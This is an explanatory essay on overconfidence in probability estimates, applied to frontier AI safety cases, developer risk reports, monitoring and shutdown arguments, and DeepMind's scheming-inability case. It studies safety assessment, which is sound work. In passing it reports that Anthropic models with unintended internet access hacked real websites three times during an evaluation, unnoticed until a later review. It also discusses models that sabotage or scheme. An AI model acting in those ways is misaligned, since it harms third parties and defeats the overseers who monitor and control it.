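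Experiments on short training programmes have given mixed results. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training exercises modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. But the study was exploratory, and it compared students matched on similar characteristics, who may still have differed in other ways.

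In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) gave one group a score after every answer and told them at the end of each block whether they had been over- or underconfident. Calibration did not improve in this group or in a group that received less feedback.

Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. The intelligence analysts received feedback on true-or-false questions throughout the course and still became more underconfident. Kelly and Mandel suggest that the course may have been one-sided, since it repeatedly warned about overconfidence and paid little attention to underconfidence.

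Ferretti and colleagues left feedback out of their experiment because decision analysts often deal with one-off choices whose results won't be known for many years. For example, an expert who estimates how far the sea will rise in a century can't use the outcome to correct her next estimate.

### Weighting experts by their past performance

Analysts can avoid this delay by asking seed questions, whose answers they know but the experts don't. They can use the experts' scores on these questions to decide how much weight to give each person's distribution when combining them. This doesn't require the experts to become better calibrated, and no prompt hints that they should sound less sure. The Campylobacter study included seed questions.

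The scoring has to reward narrow intervals as well as accurate ones, or an expert could earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. A short set of questions gives a noisy score. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has about a 7% chance of capturing seven or fewer of the true values in her 90% intervals. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time has about a 38% chance of capturing eight or more. Ten questions can therefore help identify an expert who is badly overprecise, but they can't reliably separate well-calibrated experts from moderately overprecise ones.

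Weighting also assumes that people who do well on seed questions will do well on the questions that matter. Knol and colleagues doubt this when the seed questions are outside the expert's field, such as asking a doctor for the weight of the Earth. They treat performance on seed questions as a stand-in for performance on the real ones, but give no evidence that weighting makes the combined distribution more accurate. Weighting could also make the distribution too narrow. If two experts give ranges that don't overlap, an equally weighted average covers both, while giving one expert nearly all the weight mostly discards the other's range.

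Another option is to correct the distributions afterwards. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, propose a one-parameter formula for adjusting a person's whole distribution, and illustrate it with a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. This is a more careful version of automatic stretching, because the analyst can use past forecasts to estimate how much correction people need and in which direction. Quarterly economic forecasts soon provide enough of a record to do this. For a risk that experts will estimate only once, the analyst would have to take the correction from seed questions and hope that the experts are about as overprecise about the risk as they are on those questions.

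## Probabilities of failure in AI safety cases

AI developers have to judge whether a new system could cause a disaster, without a long record of similar disasters to check their estimates against. They can set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers already make safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their plans for managing risk. But adoption is limited and inconsistent, and people disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

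A team that is too sure of its safety case may release a system it should have held back. But none of the experiments on uncertainty prompts involved people writing safety cases, so using their results to advise developers requires some inference.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case about cyberattacks, using a template by Goemans and colleagues. The case's main claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

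Developers can test how much a system helps with conventional attacks, but not how much it would help with attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For those, the safety case relies on taking the system offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the new attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within the next five, and the company has to shut the system down within one more day. The evidence that the company can shut it down that quickly is a successful test of the shutdown procedure.

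That evidence is good only if the test resembles a real emergency, when a shutdown would cost the company money. An argument therefore needs side-claims, such as "the test was realistic", to connect the evidence to the claim it is meant to support. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of the argument a defeater. Here, the defeater is that executives might not follow the procedure under pressure.

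A safety case can involve two probabilities. One is a chance of harm, which the claim itself may state, as in "the chance of an attack costing over a billion dollars is no more than 1%". The other is how confident people can be that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to confidence in a forecast of a sunny day. If such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in them. A developer can often increase confidence by claiming less, since "the risk is below 1%" is easier to support than "there is no risk".

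*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents an example safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The main claim is that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000 over three months.

A safety claim that includes a number still needs a statement of confidence. In a made-up example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a company accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. Whether that is safe enough depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the company's uncertainty about the true score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that the score is above the limit is about 8%. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the chance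 is less than 0.1%. An overprecise team would consider the margin comfortable in both cases.

### How doubts add up

The shutdown argument has seven parts: three judgements about evidence and four side-claims. Barrett and colleagues combine people's confidence in the parts in two ways:

product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

sum of doubts: confidence is at least 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

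One example used illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, along with some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the whole argument. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a result below zero, which was rounded up to zero. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, a team would need to be about 99.3% confident in every part, and the argument is only a fragment of a much larger safety case.

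Slight overconfidence about each part of an argument can therefore produce much greater overconfidence about the whole. Suppose a team is 99.3% confident in each of seven parts, but such judgements are right only 95% of the time. The product rule then gives the whole argument a probability of about 70% (0.95⁷), not the 95% the team believes. Barrett and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their method.

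The product rule assumes that the parts are independent, but they may not be, because the same staff and budget may cover both monitoring and shutdown. If the parts tend to succeed or fail together, the probability that the argument holds is higher than the product. Barrett and colleagues say that summing the doubts also depends on independence, but one minus the sum is a valid lower limit on that probability however the parts are related.

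Both methods also penalise thoroughness. When a team writes down a previously unstated assumption, it adds another doubt, so its calculated confidence falls even though its argument is clearer. That fall is a correction if the team had been treating the assumption as certain. But if its original numbers already allowed for the doubt, the team has now counted it twice. The same could happen after an uncertainty prompt, so a fall in calculated confidence wouldn't prove that the team had noticed anything new.

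Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed this approach to safety cases, allow manual adjustments for such problems but concede that reliable absolute figures may often be impossible to obtain. Barrett and colleagues still recommend the process, since looking for the weakest parts of an argument can improve it even if nobody trusts the final number. In 2025 they knew of no standard guidelines on how AI developers should assess confidence, whereas carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have standards that specify how much rigour a given risk requires.

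### What developers publish

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states its overall conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from help with known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from help with new types of weapon as low but with substantial uncertainty.

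Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its main claims about misalignment, which roughly means a model working towards something its developers would object to. Anthropic divides this risk into several types and treats each as the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. But it describes these factors with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" rather than numbers, so nobody can multiply them to check the result.

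Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The safety case doesn't give a probability of failure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the company didn't define severe harm or analyse how rigorous the argument needed to be. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case when deciding to release the model or written it only as research.

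Other developers may publish numerical estimates, and any developer may use them internally. But the figures for RobotCorp and the 0.18 risk score are teaching examples, not developers' assessments of real systems. The *International AI Safety Report* also cites an analysis of 20 organisations by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Most of the organisations combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their safeguards worked in practice.

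Verbal ratings, like confidence ratings in the laboratory, have no objective benchmark. If nothing goes wrong for ten years, either "low" or "very low" could have been right. But a figure such as 0.1% can make a guess look like a measurement. A wide enough range, with an explanation of how the developer arrived at it, would avoid both problems.

The August report also gives a real example of a developer becoming less certain. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. An uncertainty prompt should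 have much the same effect on an overprecise estimate. However, Anthropic was responding to incidents, not to a question about what its staff might be missing, and senior people disagreed about whether to raise the rating.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A low estimate of risk usually depends on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, show how to allow for this:

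P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if it is not) × P(not sound)

Suppose a developer puts the chance of failure at 0.1% if its argument is sound, and is 95% sure that it is. If the argument is unsound, the developer thinks the chance of failure is 10%. The total is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the headline figure of 0.1%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer added safeguards that reduced the headline figure to zero without making the argument any more reliable, the total would still be 0.5%.

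The table shows how the total depends on the other two inputs when the headline figure stays at 0.1%.

| Confidence that the argument is sound | Failure if unsound: 1% | Failure if unsound: 10% | Failure if unsound: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 95% | 0.15% | 0.60% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 10% |

These inputs are invented, as are those in an example from Ord and colleagues, who imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

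One objection is that doubt about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but when an estimate is extremely low, practically any other estimate would be higher. The objection is stronger in the AI example, where the estimate is 0.1% rather than one in a billion. An unsound safety case doesn't make a system dangerous, and the system may have safeguards that the argument left out. The developer therefore needs a separate reason to think that failure would be more likely if its argument were wrong.

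Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument helps even though it could be flawed too. In the developer's example, if two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If one sound argument is enough to keep the chance of failure at 0.1%, the total chance of failure falls from 0.6% to about 0.12%. But two arguments from the same company may rely on the same tests or share an assumption. If there is a 2% chance that a shared mistake makes both unsound, the total is about 0.3%.

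### How often are arguments wrong?

To justify the 5% in the example, Ord and colleagues begin with retractions of scientific papers. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share of papers with flaws is probably higher. Calculation errors are also common. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose.

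AI safety cases are newer than most scientific methods and deal with systems that developers don't fully understand. More than 1 in 100 probably contain a serious flaw, but this is an inference, since Ord and colleagues were writing mainly about physics and other natural risks. A flaw also doesn't always matter. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is strictly false but good enough for many purposes, so Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory is adequate instead of whether it is correct.

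They suggest thinking about three kinds of error separately:

P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate if the theory is) × P(calculations are correct)

In Google DeepMind's safety case, the theory is that an AI system could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. Applying the theory to Gemini also requires assuming that test tasks are a good guide to what the model could do inside the company. The calculations are the test scores. A team that checked only the scores could be very sure of them and still be wrong about the conclusion.

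The outside reviewers found the most serious problem in the theory. They point to a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which cost it over $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike losses meet the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss does not. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a misaligned AI system would get the opportunity to do something similar. But nobody had to hide anything to cause the damage, so stealth isn't always necessary, which weakens an argument that relies on the model's lack of it.

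### Applying the laboratory results

In Walters and colleagues' clearest experiment, listing unknowns lowered people's average stated probability of being right from 67.8% to 62.8%. None of the researchers mentioned above has calculated what the same prompt would do to a developer's estimate of 0.1%, so any answer is an inference.

How much reflection would change a failure estimate depends on how one describes the laboratory result. The odds people gave of being right fell by a fifth, from about 2.1:1 to about 1.7:1. A failure estimate of 0.1% means odds of 999:1 that the system won't fail. Cutting these by a fifth gives about 800:1, which raises the failure estimate to about 0.125%. Expressed as a probability, the same laboratory result is a fall of five percentage points. Taking five points off a 99.9% chance of safety raises the failure estimate to 5.1%.

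A third possibility is that the prompt pulls people towards 50%, as Walters and colleagues expected for questions with two options. Their participants' average moved 28% of the way to 50%. If a developer who saw the options as "fails" and "doesn't fail" moved by the same proportion, an estimate of 0.1% would rise to about 14%.

The experiments don't show which of these is right, because they involved much less extreme probabilities. Walters and colleagues' public data might help. Someone who was 90% sure without the prompt should drop to about 88% if the effect is a fixed cut in odds, 85% if it is a fixed number of points, and 79% if it is a fixed pull towards 50%. But even a clear answer would be hard to extend from 90% to 99.9%, and people who can't answer below 50% may respond differently from people who can.

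The result applies better to a developer's estimate of how likely its argument is to be sound than to its estimate of how often a system fails, because participants were judging whether their own answers were right. The table compares the two estimates, using the earlier example with a total of 0.6%.

| What the prompt changes | Same cut in odds | Five-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| Failure estimate if the argument is sound (0.1% before) | 0.125%, for a total of 0.62% | 5.1%, for a total of 5.3% |
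| Confidence that the argument is sound (95% before) | 93.8%, for a total of 0.71% | 90%, for a total of 1.1% |

The choice between odds and percentage points matters much less when the prompt changes confidence in the argument. This is a reason to ask developers what could be wrong with their argument and calculate the total failure probability for them, instead of asking them to reflect and then give a new one. Developers then also don't have to combine the two kinds of uncertainty themselves, which Soll and colleagues' participants did badly.

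None of these totals is a proper correction, because nobody knows how overconfident developers are about their safety cases. A fall of 5 points suited Walters and colleagues' participants because they had been overconfident by about that much. The type of prompt also matters. In Soll and colleagues' experiment, having people only rate their own knowledge had no effect on their overprecision on average, so a developer who has to state a confidence level without looking for specific gaps may still say 95%.

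### Rare events and missing feedback

Researchers can check people's calibration on quiz questions, but rarely on failure probabilities as low as 0.1%. After n independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on a system's failure rate is about 3/n, so a claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to support it. The claim about RobotCorp would require 30,000 failure-free three-month periods, or 7,500 years. Many companies together could collect that much experience sooner, but they would all be using the same AI model, so one hidden flaw could affect them all.

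A few weeks without a disaster are weak evidence about rare disasters. In its review, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR thought some of the supporting claims were weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are evidence that the model doesn't often cause serious trouble, but nobody could use them to tell a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.6% chance.

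Having no known incidents is also reassuring only if the developer would have noticed them. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites three times, but the company discovered this only in a later review. A team that assumes no incidents occurred because it saw none is leaving out its uncertainty about its own monitoring.

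Paying people for accuracy wouldn't help much either. Several of the laboratory experiments based rewards on squared errors, and such rewards barely differ between small probabilities. If the true chance of failure is 0.6%, an engineer who says 0.1% has a Brier score only 0.000025 worse, on average, than one who says 0.6%. Engineers would have almost no financial reason to work out which figure was right, although one is six times the other.

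Mistakes in safety arguments are discovered more often than catastrophes happen, so developers could learn more from the mistakes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic discovered in 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running for eleven months on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

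Anthropic used a model to search the conversations, and staff read 62 of those it had flagged as high risk, along with a random sample of 30 from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The February argument was flawed, but probably no harm resulted. One such case doesn't show how often safety arguments are wrong. But a developer that recorded how many of its past claims had needed correcting would have a better basis than intuition for the 5% in the earlier calculation. The record would omit undiscovered flaws, so it would tend to make the arguments look more reliable than they are.

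### Incentives

Unlike a student who admits doubt about Andrew Jackson, a developer who admits doubt about a system's safety may have to delay a product. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case for one's own system as motivated reasoning, because the writers are trying to show that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is. They argue that this makes the writers prone to overconfidence and to looking for evidence that supports what they already believe.

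This could weaken an uncertainty prompt even if people answered it honestly. A team might list several real gaps and decide that none of them matters. It might also lower one number and then change another to compensate. In the earlier example, lowering confidence in the argument from 95% to 90% raises the total probability of failure from 0.6% to 1.1%. If the team then lowers its estimate of the probability of failure given a wrong argument from 10% to 5%, the total returns to 0.6%. Writing down all three numbers before the prompt would make such compensating changes easier to spot.

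Barrett and colleagues propose that the team look for flaws in its own work first, followed by colleagues who didn't help to write it, and finally outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution and the defence are both biased but their argument can still lead to a good verdict. As evidence, they mention an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. The example shows that outsiders can find serious flaws, but not that the two sides' biases will cancel out and leave an accurate probability.

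METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for that risk, although METR had seen some unpublished material. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had much less information. Each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, with little contact with the company. A reviewer who can't see the evidence may be right to have low confidence in an argument even if it is sound.

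### Unknowns that nobody lists

Barrett and colleagues have proposed uncertainty prompts for safety cases. They suggest premortems and provide a checklist of questions about whether developers have considered how their system might interact with other technologies, whether their evaluations could have missed a capability, and whether they have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable. Some of these questions direct attention to particular gaps, but a developer could truthfully say that it has acknowledged unpredictable risks without changing its estimate. Barrett and colleagues didn't test whether the checklist makes people's confidence more accurate.

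The RobotCorp paper goes further by asking the decision-maker to write a statement of how well she understands the system and the argument for its safety. She lists what she doesn't understand and whether each gap matters, and she should treat any unease as a possible sign of a flaw she hasn't identified. This resembles the prompt to consider the unknowns. Asking whether each gap matters might also stop people from losing confidence over irrelevant ones. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have not yet tried their tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

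A list of possible failures can include only those that people are able to think of. Anthropic's August report describes eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that safeguards would probably stop it. thezvi finds the list useful but objects that dealing with eight dangers one has thought of is little evidence about the others. People prepare for the dangers on their list, so those dangers aren't a fair sample of what could go wrong.

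Some gaps are easier to find than others. Anthropic's staff presumably knew that the feedback platforms existed, so a specific question such as "Which conversations do the filters not cover?" might have uncovered the problem, though "What don't we know?" probably wouldn't have. But a team can't describe a kind of cyberattack that nobody has invented, whatever question it is asked. Barrett and colleagues point out that this also makes it hard to estimate the risk that monitoring will miss such an attack, and suggest putting more effort into making systems resilient.

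An advantage of Ord and colleagues' formula is that a developer can allow for flaws without knowing what they are. After finding the gap in its filters, Anthropic said that similar problems were more likely to exist. A developer could express that by lowering its confidence in the whole argument, even if it had no specific flaw to add to the list. But the size of the reduction would still be a judgement, and people who are overprecise in their other estimates may be overprecise in this one too.

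### Estimates from language models

Language models can produce probabilities quickly and repeatedly, but there is little evidence that prompting them solves these problems. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play different experts and revise their forecasts over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. When the researchers asked about flaws in the cyber safety case, the panel gave similar answers each time, such as a 67% chance that commercial pressure would discourage shutdowns. But copies of one model can agree because they share the same mistake, and calibration on ordinary forecasts doesn't show that a model can tell 0.1% from 0.6%. More elaborate prompts can make answers worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not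 Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking models to attach weights to several estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points, while using those weights to calculate the average made almost no difference. That study measured errors and inconsistencies in the models' answers, not overprecision. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, describes a planned study that will use belief distributions to compare overprecision in people and models. Models may be more useful for finding flaws than for supplying the final number. Anthropic had Claude compare a draft of the August report with internal records, and Claude found that one section was more reassuring than the records justified, a criticism Anthropic called fair. But because the reviewer was itself a Claude model, it might have overlooked the same things as the models it was helping to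 assess.
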